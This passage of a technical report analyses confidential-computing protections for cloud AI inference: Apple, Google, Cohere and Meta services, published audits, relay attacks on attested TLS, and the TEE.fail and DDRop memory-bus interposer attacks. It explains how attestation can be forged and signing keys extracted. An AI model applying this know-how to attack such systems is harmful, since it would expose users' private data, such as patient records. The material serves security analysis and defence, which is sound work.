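Another finding is that a compromised node could link the doctor's requests to one another. Each one-time token contains a hash of both the long-lived token and a random value called a salt. Only the node that handles a request receives both tokens and the salt, which together let it tell which requests came from the same long-lived token. This doesn't reveal the doctor's name. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

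They also found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with a stateless service, but also with a server that secretly stored requests without using them.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the Apple-approved program that sets up a node when it starts. The program didn't properly check where it was writing files, so an attacker who supplied the node's configuration could write files with full administrative rights and redirect the node's operational data, including data about inference, to another server. This broke the guarantee that only pre-approved information leaves a node.

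Apple describes the flaw in more restrained terms in MITRE's public vulnerability database (*CVE-2026-20685*, 2026), as one that might let an attacker in a privileged network position leak sensitive information. Apple fixed it and paid $150,000, the maximum on its original price list for exposing user data from such a position. Apple's openness let Sentry's researcher find the flaw, but only after Apple had released the code. The researcher used the Virtual Research Environment, and a validation function that could have prevented the flaw was empty in the published source.

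### What had arrived by December 2026

MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that the Google version was incomplete when Apple announced it. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. It also promised to publish all the software, provide research tools and give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode. An updated Security Guide was due later in the year.

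There was no clear public sign by early December that Apple had completed the protections, opened the live nodes to researchers or added the Google version to the guide. None of the topics ConductAtlas recorded in July mentions Google Cloud, and it found no change to the guide's front page between 14 August and 21 October. Apple could have revised individual chapters without changing that page, or released the update later. Until researchers can examine the Google nodes, the evidence for the ledger and the double roots of trust comes from the companies that built them.

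Sandhu also asks what would happen if a government demanded something of Google that Apple would have resisted. If the protections work, Google holds only encrypted requests, and phones would reject the software if Google changed it. But Google controls the buildings, and InfoQ reports that the companies haven't disclosed which regions host the nodes. A government could also order Apple to approve software that records requests. Phones would accept that release, though it would leave a permanent entry in the log.

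### Google's and Cohere's services

Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports a four-level scale that Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, proposed for services like these. Level 0 relies on company policy. Level 1 requires an isolated, auditable system. Level 2 adds public verification, anonymous access and protection against attacks that single out particular users. Level 3 adds defences against supply-chain tampering and side channels (data leaks through signals such as timing). The scale is useful, but its upper levels closely follow Apple's own design.

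Google's Private AI Compute uses Google's own TPUs, so one company provides both the hardware and the service, as with PCC on Apple's chips. Google claims that only attested workloads run on its trusted nodes, that administrators can't access them, and that the nodes verify one another before exchanging data. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of the system, including its attestation, its transparency log and a relay that hides users' internet addresses. Google said it had fixed some of the problems NCC Group found or was working on them. NCC Group also noted that the system relies on proprietary hardware and is centralised on Google's internal infrastructure. Users therefore don't have the independent second root of trust that Apple says it requires on Google Cloud.

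Cohere launched the encrypted version of Model Vault on 16 September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the service's CVMs run on Intel or AMD processors and use NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Cohere claims that neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data. It plans to open-source the full serving software so auditors can check whether the software keeps or leaks anything.

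Cohere also says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the system verifies the machine for each request or only when it starts. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment, which keeps customers apart but gives up non-targetability. If the hospital used Model Vault, an attacker inside the cloud provider who learned which machines served the hospital would know where to look for its records.

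## Meta's Private Processing and the flaw in attested connections

Meta's Private Processing sends WhatsApp messages to an AI model on Meta's servers, for example to summarise an unread group chat. WhatsApp encrypts messages from phone to phone, so Meta can't normally read them. To preserve this privacy, Meta runs the model inside CVMs that are meant to keep out its own staff. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the service uses NVIDIA H100 GPUs and AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

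### What Fastly and Cloudflare do

Suppose the doctor asks WhatsApp to summarise a group chat in which her colleagues discuss a patient. The request takes a route much like the one in Apple's service:

1. Get a credential. Her phone obtains an anonymous token, which shows that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp but not whose phone it is.
2. Use the relay. The phone encrypts its traffic for Meta's gateway and sends it through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. As with Apple's relay, this hides the phone's internet address from the gateway.
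3. Connect to a CVM. The gateway chooses a CVM without knowing who is asking. The phone and the CVM set up a second encrypted connection inside the first, and the CVM sends an attestation report.
4. Check the log. The phone confirms that Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, has signed the measurements of the CVM's software.
5. Summarise. The CVM passes the messages to a second CVM, which runs the model, and returns the summary to the phone.

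Fastly also distributes the gateway's public keys. If Meta did this itself, it could give the doctor a key that nobody else had and recognise her requests by it.

Cloudflare's log is meant to stop Meta from secretly running a program that copies messages. Meta has to submit every program's hash to the log. It promises to release the programs to eligible researchers, but keeps the model weights and system prompts private. Unlike Sigstore's log, this one has no hash tree, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it.

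Some features send data outside these protections. Once the phone has a CVM, certain features contact it directly over Meta's network, which can reveal the phone's IP address to Meta. If web search is on, the model can write up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters, and send them unencrypted through Meta to a search company. Users can see the queries and turn web search off, but a question about a patient's rare disease could leave the CVM this way.

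### Two security reviews

Meta hired two security companies, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to examine the service before launch. NCC Group's report is *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), and Trail of Bits' is *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). Both are dated 26 August 2025. The Trail of Bits team had full access to the source code and assumed that attackers could be Meta employees with physical access to the servers.

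| | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 115 person-days | 12 engineer-weeks |
| Findings | 21 | 28 (8 high severity, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational) |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | None | 4, including 2 of high severity |
| Left open | 5, all low or informational | 8, all low or informational |

The most instructive findings concern data that the CVM loaded but the hardware did not measure. The host gave each CVM a disk of settings after the measurement, and one of those settings could make the CVM load an extra program. A Meta employee could have used such a program to copy every message while the attestation report still matched the expected measurement. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings and checks their values.

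The host also supplied tables that describe the machine's hardware, and these were not part of the measurement either. A false table could define an imaginary device with access to the CVM's memory. Meta replaced the start-up software with a version that checks the tables against a measured hash.

A third flaw was in how the phone identified processors with outdated firmware, which it has to reject. It took the version number from the attestation report, which compromised firmware can falsify. AMD's certificate for the processor also contains the version, and the firmware can't forge the certificate. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the phone now checks the certificate too.

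NCC Group found that the host could take data out of a CVM by attaching network connections to it, and that an attacker could use an old CVM image with known vulnerabilities indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems. Trail of Bits also noticed the lack of expiry dates but rated it informational, while NCC Group listed the old images among its three most notable findings, so the number of serious findings depends partly on who rates them.

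The two partly fixed high-severity findings are that CVM builds are not fully reproducible and that the phone did not check whether a processor belonged to Meta. Signing keys that researchers extracted from AMD processors are available online, and AMD still issues certificates for those chips. Someone inside Meta's network could have used such a key to forge an attestation report.

Meta now publishes a hash of the certificate for each of its processors in Cloudflare's log and considers this sufficient. Hess and colleagues consider it only a partial fix, because outsiders can't tell from the log whether a listed processor is intact. NCC Group considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log identified the devices, so its more favourable verdict depends on a list that outsiders can't fully check.

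### From replayed reports to relayed ones

Another high-severity finding was that the phone could not check whether Meta's attestation report was fresh. The report contained the CVM's public key but no value chosen by the phone, so an attacker who stole one private key could have reused the matching report to impersonate the CVM indefinitely from an ordinary computer.

Hess and colleagues recommended adding a nonce (a fresh random challenge from the phone), and Meta did so. The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, but the attacker can still request a new one from a genuine CVM and pass it on immediately.

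The phone has to verify that the machine whose attestation it checked is the one at the other end of its encrypted connection. During the TLS handshake, which sets up the connection's keys, the phone generates a secret number x and sends gˣ, where g is a public value. The server generates a secret y and sends gʸ. Both can then compute gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ can't do.

Services such as Meta's send the attestation report during the handshake, a method called intra-handshake attestation. The key that will encrypt the user's messages doesn't exist at that point, so the report has to refer to something else, such as the phone's nonce or the server's public key.

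Suppose the report contains only the nonce, and an attacker sits between the phone and the CVM:

1. The phone sends its nonce and gˣ. The attacker intercepts them.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to a genuine CVM and sends it the same nonce.
3. The CVM returns a genuine report containing the nonce.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the phone with gᶻ, where z is the attacker's own secret number.
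5. The phone finds a valid signature, approved software and its own nonce. It encrypts the messages with a key derived from gˣᶻ, which the attacker can also compute.

Putting the CVM's public key in the report normally prevents this. The phone then requires the other end to sign the handshake with the matching private key, which the attacker doesn't have. But if that key has leaked, the attacker can sign at step 4 and the phone accepts the connection.

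### What the formal analysis proved

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The model treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable, so any attack ProVerif finds comes from the protocol's logic.

The property they tested is that whenever a client accepts a report e on a connection with key x, and a server issued e on a connection with key y, x must equal y (here x and y are connection keys, not the secret numbers above). A relay violates this because the attacker's two connections have different keys.

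They tested the property for three keys, which TLS derives in this order:

- The shared secret gˣʸ.
- The handshake key, which protects the rest of the handshake.
- The application key, which protects the user's messages.

Binding the report to the application key implies the other two bindings, and it is the one that protects the doctor's messages. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, gives these results:

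| What the report contains | Who uses it, according to Sardar | Strongest binding |
|---|---|---|
| The nonce from the TLS handshake | Meta | None |
| A separate attestation nonce | Nobody listed | None |
| An early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | Nobody listed | Shared secret |
| The server's public key | Nobody listed | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Nobody listed | Shared secret |
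| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | None |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft | Shared secret |
| The researchers' own proposal | Nobody yet | Handshake key |

None of the methods reached the application key. The researchers suspect that no purely intra-handshake method can do so without extra assumptions, but they have not proved this. These results differ from those of March 2026, when Sardar's *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reported that none of the methods reached even the shared secret.

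### What the attacker needs

The official vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, is narrower than the research. As reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), it covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in CVMs on AMD or Intel processors. The attacker must be able to extract the private key that the CVM uses for the TLS connection. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* explains that this takes physical access or an advanced attack on the processor, such as a side-channel attack. Sardar and colleagues add that a software bug could leak the key, or that another program might have access to it because someone supplied the key to the CVM from outside.

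The record has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar points out that this is higher than the scores of several known attacks on TEE hardware and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is misleading because it lists TEE.fail as having no severity. That attack has no CVE or score, but it can do serious harm.

Cocos AI acknowledged the attack in February 2026 in a post called *TLS and TEEs*. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July with a score of 7.4, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived its prototype the same month. Sardar reports that other IETF participants have reproduced the results. His team has not published working attack code and says it took no data from any real system.

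### Does the attack work on WhatsApp?

Sardar lists Meta's service as vulnerable on the grounds that its report contains only the TLS nonce. But Hess and colleagues found that the report contained a hash of the CVM's public key even before Meta added the nonce. Meta also writes that the report contains both and that the phone checks them. If Meta's description is accurate, the five-step relay above would fail against WhatsApp unless the attacker also had the CVM's private key.

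Stealing that key in time would be difficult because Meta's CVMs create a new key pair for every connection request. The attacker would have to extract the key while the doctor's phone was still waiting for the handshake to finish, and repeat this for each new connection. The attacker would also need to sit between the phone and the CVM. A Meta insider could arrange this, because Meta's gateway removes the outer layer of encryption and forwards the inner connection.

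An attacker who can take keys from a running CVM may be able to read its messages directly. A relay would therefore be most useful to someone who can attack one genuine CVM but wants messages sent to others. The attacker could run Meta's published software on their own processor, where they had time and physical access, and relay reports from it. Meta's list of processors should make such an outside machine detectable.

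Meta doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the CVE, and Sardar's timeline of vendor acknowledgements doesn't include the company. The October 2026 version of Meta's security guide does mention attackers who steal a connection's private key, and it names the nonce as the defence. The nonce stops attackers from replaying old reports, but it doesn't stop a live relay.

Sardar also claims that Meta's reports lack freshness because they use the TLS nonce instead of a separate one. Trail of Bits considers the freshness problem solved, and the phone's choice of a new TLS nonce for each connection supports this view. The relay is a separate problem that Trail of Bits' reviewers missed, and one of them told Sardar that the review had not used formal methods. In its 2026 account of the audit, Trail of Bits recommends attesting to a value derived from the handshake, which goes further than the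 nonce it originally proposed.

### Diversion attacks

In earlier work, Sardar found a different weakness, which allows what he calls a diversion attack. Attestation doesn't show whose machine is answering, so an attacker can redirect a connection from the intended server to a compromised machine elsewhere that appears to run the same approved software. In a relay attack, the attacker instead passes a report from one connection to another, so the machine that receives the messages is not the one that produced the report.

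Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS, in which the server creates its report before the handshake, and on an IETF draft for intra-handshake attestation. The later analysis found relay attacks even though it started from a version of the protocol that already resisted diversion, so fixing diversion does not fix relaying.

Press reports have confused diversion attacks with relay attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes the problem as a diversion attack but cites the seven tests for relay attacks. A hospital that wants protection from both needs to know who owns the server and what it runs. An ordinary certificate for the server's name can show who owns it, as long as the client checks the certificate together with the attestation.

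### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar's preferred solution is to send the report after the handshake. By then, both ends can derive an exporter, a value computed from the secrets of that connection, and the CVM can include it in the report. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different exporters, so the phone would detect that the value in the report didn't match its own, even if the attacker had stolen the CVM's TLS key.

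This method also allows attestation to be repeated later, which matters for long-lived connections. The client must hold back its data until the first report arrives, or the attacker will receive the data before the check. Sardar believes the method can bind a report to the application key, but says the formal analysis of his proposal is still under way.

### Sending secrets only to an attested key

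Apple uses another approach, encrypting the data itself to an attested key instead of relying on the connection to keep it secret. An attacker who relays the attestation report then receives only ciphertext. But if the matching private key leaks, the attacker can decrypt the data without a relay.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends a related method in which the operator attests each TEE first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and builds the encrypted connections from that secret. A machine that never passed attestation therefore can't join. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells this approach, and his claim that it makes diversion impossible assumes the secret never leaks. If many machines share one secret, a thief who gets it from any of them can impersonate them all.

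Van Lare also argues that the headlines wrongly blamed the hardware. The researchers assumed that the processor isolates its contents and signs accurate reports, and they showed that a protocol can still misuse a genuine report. He is right that this doesn't break remote attestation itself, but the protocol and hardware flaws can combine, because an attacker may use a hardware flaw to get the TLS key. Someone who extracts the processor's attestation key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, can forge reports without a relay, so neither repair would help.

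### Where the IETF stood in late 2026

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is developing a standard for attested connections. The main draft for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn in July 2026. In mid-August, the group still had three individual proposals before it. Two combine attestation during and after the handshake, and the third attests only afterwards.

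Sardar argues that both combined designs remain vulnerable and add complexity without any security benefit that he knows of. He co-wrote the third proposal, so he has a stake in the outcome. SC Media reported in July that the group was making formal verification part of its work, which should let others check his claims against each design.

The dispute continued into September, when Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) published the 21st revision of their critique, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, now with eight authors. They expect further CVEs with scores of up to 9.8, but as of August these were their own estimates and still under review. There was no sign of a finished standard by early December.

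## Attacks on the memory bus: TEE.fail and DDRop

The attestation schemes described so far assume that a genuine processor keeps its signing keys secret and reports its measurements accurately. Researchers have broken both assumptions on current Intel servers by attaching cheap electronics to the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory modules.

They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. A passive interposer only records the traffic, while an active one changes it. Four attacks of this kind became public between autumn 2025 and September 2026:

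| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Copied an attestation key from Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | Read and changed SGX memory; falsified attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Copied attestation keys from Intel machines and signing keys from a CVM on AMD |
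| DDRop | DDR5 | Makes writes disappear | Read a victim's CVM and falsified a measurement on Intel's TDX |

WireTap and Battering RAM work only on DDR4, an older type of memory. The Battering RAM device costs $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail and DDRop work on DDR5, which today's cloud servers use. Both also require control of the host's software, which a dishonest operator already has.

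### What Intel gave up to protect more memory

The first version of SGX encrypted the data that the processor sent to memory and kept counters that changed with each write. It arranged the counters in a tree, much like the hash tree in Sigstore's log, with the top level stored on the processor. If someone altered the memory or put back an old copy, the values no longer matched. SGX therefore provided both integrity and freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the version most recently written.

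The tree was hard to enlarge. Each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight, but the processor then has to fetch more of the tree from memory whenever it reads data, as Johnson, Makaram and colleagues explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first published by Intel in 2021). Intel gives 256 MB as the limit for its earlier Xeon server processors, and *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, gives 512 MB for early SGX in general. Later two-processor servers protect up to 1 TB. That is 4,096 (8⁴) times as much as 256 MB, so the tree would have needed four more levels to cover it.

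Intel removed the tree instead. Its server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which adds only a small delay to each access. Intel added other checks to keep malicious software out. For example, the hardware marks which memory belongs to a TEE and returns a fixed value if ordinary software tries to read it.

These checks don't replace the tree against someone who can reach the wiring. Intel now offers two versions of its server protection, a default called logical integrity and an option called cryptographic integrity. The second stores a short authentication tag with each 64-byte piece of memory, in space that would otherwise hold error-correction data, so the memory becomes somewhat less reliable. Johnson and colleagues and Intel (2026) describe the protection against physical attacks as follows:

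| Property | Early SGX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" confidentiality means the encryption protects against an attacker who sees the encrypted memory once, such as a thief who removes a memory module, but not against one who watches it change.

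This was public by August 2020, when Dr. Greg (2020), in *Document SGX micro architecture and kernel internals*, quoted draft Linux documentation noting that the new design lost integrity and replay protection and that an attacker would need an interposer to benefit. That requirement seemed demanding at the time. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

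### How equal ciphertexts reveal data

AES-XTS is deterministic, so if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice with the same key, it produces the same ciphertext. The result also depends on the address, so the same data at two different addresses encrypts to different ciphertext. The processor encrypts each 64-byte piece of memory as four separate 16-byte blocks.

Suppose a CVM loads the hospital's records into the same place one after another, and one 16-byte block holds nothing except the result of a blood test. The attacker has also submitted a record with a known result. The ciphertexts here are invented and shortened:

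| Record | Test result | Ciphertext on the memory bus |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Negative | 4e91…d2 |
| Patient B | Negative | 4e91…d2 |
| Patient C | Positive | b07c…18 |
| Attacker's own record | Positive | b07c…18 |

The attacker can't decrypt anything but can see that patients A and B have the same result and that patient C's result matches the attacker's own positive result. With enough known examples, the attacker has a dictionary that maps ciphertexts back to data.

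A dictionary works only for blocks with few possible contents. A whole cryptographic key has far too many possible values to look up, but programs often process keys in small pieces, each with few possible values.

TEE.fail obtains signing keys by observing how a program makes ECDSA signatures. For each signature, the program multiplies a point on a mathematical curve by a one-time secret number, k. To save time, it first prepares a table of multiples, then works through k a few bits at a time, picking one table entry for each piece. If the pieces are two bits long, the table has four entries, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. If an attacker can recognise the entries by their ciphertexts and sees the program pick the third, first, fourth and second, they know that this part of k is 10 00 11 01.

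Anyone who learns k can work out the private key. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n

where h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Rearranging gives

d = (s × k − h) × r⁻¹ mod n

Everything on the right except k is public, so a single observed signature is enough. Writing signing code that takes the same time whatever the key is doesn't prevent this attack. That precaution stops an attacker from learning the key by timing the code, but here the attacker sees the encrypted values themselves.

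### TEE.fail: stolen keys

Chuang and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, built their passive interposer from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. They tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

On Intel machines, SGX and TDX attestation both depend on one small Intel-signed program that runs inside an SGX enclave. It holds a key that Intel has certified for that machine and uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. The researchers extracted the machine's certified key. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any report, with any measurements, on a computer without a TEE.

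The machine had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a platform with all current security updates. A hospital that rejected every outdated processor would still have accepted the forged reports. Intel has indicated to the researchers that an update can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors.

AMD had already introduced a defence called ciphertext hiding on Zen 5, which prevents the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory. An interposer bypasses this defence because it reads the bus directly. The researchers extracted ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside an AMD CVM. These keys belonged to the customer's software, not AMD's attestation system, so this result is narrower than the one on Intel. A thief could still use such a key to impersonate the hospital's server or sign documents in its name.

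Protecting the attestation keys better would not be enough on Intel either. The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its transactions private. Without attacking Intel's attestation software, they took one node's private key from the network's own program and used it to obtain the master key shared by all the nodes.

### How a GPU in another computer passed as local

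TEE.fail also got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking any NVIDIA key. A GPU's signed report and certificate chain don't show which CVM the GPU is attached to.

Normally the CVM's own attestation fills this gap. It lets the hospital check the software in the CVM and then rely on that software to query the GPU in the same server. If an attacker can forge the CVM's report, the hospital has no evidence of which software is relaying the GPU's response.

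Chuang and colleagues ran their programs without any TEE protection, presented a forged TDX report and passed off a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications passed the checks this way: a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a user interface for a language model. Both ran on dstack, Phala's software for running packaged programs in TDX. In the hospital's case, the operator could have read every prompt while both attestation reports appeared valid.

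TEE.fail lets an attacker trick customers into sending their data to a machine that isn't running in confidential mode. It doesn't expose data inside a GPU that really is running in that mode, so *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* goes too far in stating that the attack defeats the protections of NVIDIA's confidential computing.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

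TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus so that its old laboratory equipment could keep up, and the slowdown makes the device easier to notice. DDRop runs at full DDR5 speed. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) put the cost of the device's parts at $159, excluding research and assembly. The team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, has published the designs.

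The interposer makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place, and the processor later reads it as if it were the new data.

Suppose a doctor corrects a dose in a patient's record from 50 mg to 5 mg:

1. Memory holds the ciphertext of "50 mg".
2. The processor encrypts "5 mg" and sends it to the same address.
3. The interposer makes the write disappear.
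4. The processor reads the address, gets the old ciphertext and decrypts it to "50 mg".

The old ciphertext still decrypts because the key and address haven't changed, and nothing in it records when the processor wrote it. Early SGX would have detected the stale data at step 4, because its counter would have advanced while the data stayed the same.

Explanations of these attacks often mix up two separate weaknesses. Deterministic encryption lets an attacker build a dictionary of ciphertexts, and the lack of a freshness check lets an attacker replay old data. Randomised encryption would spoil the dictionary, but if the random value is stored next to the data, an old copy of both still decrypts. *New physical attacks* nevertheless says that randomised encryption resists replay, and names deterministic encryption as the root cause of TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM. Authentication tags alone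 don't prevent replay either, because an old tag still matches the old data. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, blames the lack of a tag that would detect replays, but Intel's cryptographic integrity mode has tags and still doesn't provide freshness. DDRop would work even against randomised encryption with tags, unless the processor also remembered which version of the data was the latest.

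### What dropped writes do to Intel TDX

Stale data becomes dangerous when it controls which physical memory a program uses. A virtual machine finds its data through page tables, which map the addresses it uses to locations in physical memory. TDX encrypts these tables and lets only Intel's trusted firmware change them, so the host can't connect one customer's CVM to another customer's memory.

When the firmware adds a new page table, it first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps the memory's old contents, which the attacker has chosen so that they decrypt to working entries. These entries let the attacker's own CVM access any location in the server's memory. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, the method succeeds every time, and it doesn't require a bug in the victim's software.

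They used this access in two ways.

**Debug access to a victim's CVM.** TDX lets developers mark a CVM as open for debugging, which allows the host to read its memory. The mark is off in production. The attacker's CVM can overwrite the data that contains the mark, but its encryption key differs from the victim's, so whatever it writes turns into random-looking noise when the processor decrypts it for the victim. This noise has a 50% chance of switching the mark on. If attempts are independent, five give a 97% chance of at least one success. The host then copies the victim's memory in readable form and puts the original ciphertext back. The victim keeps running, and its attestation looks the same as before.

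**To forge a launch measurement**, the attacker starts a CVM containing a backdoor and changes the record of what that CVM loaded at start-up. The record is encrypted with that CVM's key, so the attacker can write exact values instead of noise, including the measurement of an approved program. When the CVM requests an attestation report, Intel's firmware reads the false measurement and issues a valid report. In the hospital's case, the model company's key service would find the approved measurement in the report and release the key for the weights.

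Cryptographic integrity stops the first attack but not the second. The tag on each piece of memory depends on the encryption key, so data written by the attacker's CVM fails the check when the victim's CVM reads it. In the second attack, the data and the tag come from the attacker's CVM, and they match. Turning the mode on would therefore protect a CVM that is already running but wouldn't make attestation trustworthy.

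The forged measurement is worse in one way than TEE.fail's forged reports. The attacker doesn't steal a key, so there is no key to revoke, and the report comes from the machine it names.

DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. SEV-SNP also lacks freshness, so the interposer can make a CVM continue with old data, but the researchers demonstrated the debug access and the forged measurement on TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

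### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results, but argue that they don't promise protection against physical attacks. Intel declined to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, and kept that position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for mitigations. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

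In December 2025, AMD made an exception and released firmware updates for another attack that required physical access, though it noted in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack fell outside its threat model. So the threat model doesn't fully determine what AMD fixes. Feasibility probably matters too, since firmware can't add a counter tree to a processor built without one.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which houses the servers. Their interposer takes minutes to install, and the attacker can then do everything else through software. They list three ways to get physical access: an insider such as a technician or contractor, tampering while the server is in transit, and an order from law enforcement.

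Chuang and colleagues trace the problem to how server TEEs are used. The TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, but many services adopt them so that users don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home as long as it passes attestation. One of the researchers' targets was BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, which uses TDX to keep pending transactions private. A dishonest operator could have read these transactions and traded ahead of other users undetected.

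The vendors are right that their technical documents exclude these attacks, and Intel's did so years before anyone demonstrated them cheaply. A CVM can still be useful at a provider with well-guarded buildings, because an attacker who breaks into the host's software remotely can't plug in a circuit board. But a hospital that wants protection from the provider doesn't get it from current Intel and AMD servers. It has to trust the provider to guard the hardware and to refuse to tamper with it.

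### Proving where a machine stands

Customers worried about physical access could insist on machines in a building they trust, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a second chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Many servers contain a TPM, which records what the machine loaded at start-up and signs that record. In this design, the cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centres, and the customer checks a report from Intel's hardware and another from the TPM.

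The two reports have to come from the same machine. Otherwise an attacker could run the CVM at home and forward the TPM's questions to a rented server in a real data centre, which Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack. They prevent this by linking the reports:

- Both reports contain measurements of the CVM's start-up, and the customer compares them.
- When a tenant rents a whole server and runs its own host software, the CVM's report also contains a hash of the key that signs the TPM evidence. The TPM releases that key only if the server has started the expected host software.

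The protocol has a prototype, built with TDX on Google Cloud, and a mathematical proof that its location guarantee holds even if the host's software is malicious. It doesn't yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the runtime measurements that the comparison needs.

The proof assumes that the provider protects its hardware and doesn't attack it. Rezabek and colleagues consider this economically reasonable, because a large provider would lose more in reputation from an exposed attack than it could gain. That argument is fairly convincing for the company as a whole, but much less so for a bribed technician or a provider under a court order. The proof also assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has already used TEE.fail to steal a key from another Intel processor.

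### Lists of approved processors

A stricter approach is to accept reports only from specific processors that their owners keep in a known place. Intel suggests that owners show which platform certificates they hold, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing such lists. Meta's published list of processors and Apple's hardware ledger serve a similar purpose.

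Such a list excludes a processor in an attacker's home, but it doesn't prevent tampering with a listed machine. A technician who extracted a key from a listed processor could forge reports anywhere until the operator removed that processor from the list. With DDRop, a listed machine in the right building would issue the false report itself, so the report could pass both the location and list checks.

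Apple's attestation of the host software may offer more protection against DDRop, because the attack requires control of the host. No published test shows whether attestation would stop it.

### Looking for interposers at start-up

Intel's firmware already tests the memory for aliases before it enables confidential computing. An alias is a pair of addresses that lead to the same place in memory, which would let an attacker reach protected data through an unprotected address.

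Battering RAM defeated this kind of check with an interposer that behaved like ordinary wiring while the machine started and began redirecting addresses only later. A device that someone can switch on later can evade any one-time test in the same way.

Checking the speed of the memory bus could reveal TEE.fail's interposer but not DDRop's, which doesn't slow the bus. Physical inspection is more promising, as long as someone other than the suspected operator takes part, as an outside observer does in Apple's checks of its own servers.

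### Restoring freshness

The most complete fix would be a version of early SGX's counter tree that scales to large servers. The processor would then reject stale data regardless of where the machine was or who had opened it. *SecScale* (2024) is one research design for a server TEE with this protection. Chuang and colleagues also call for research on combining large memories with stronger encryption. These changes have to be made in the processor, so they would not help servers already in use.

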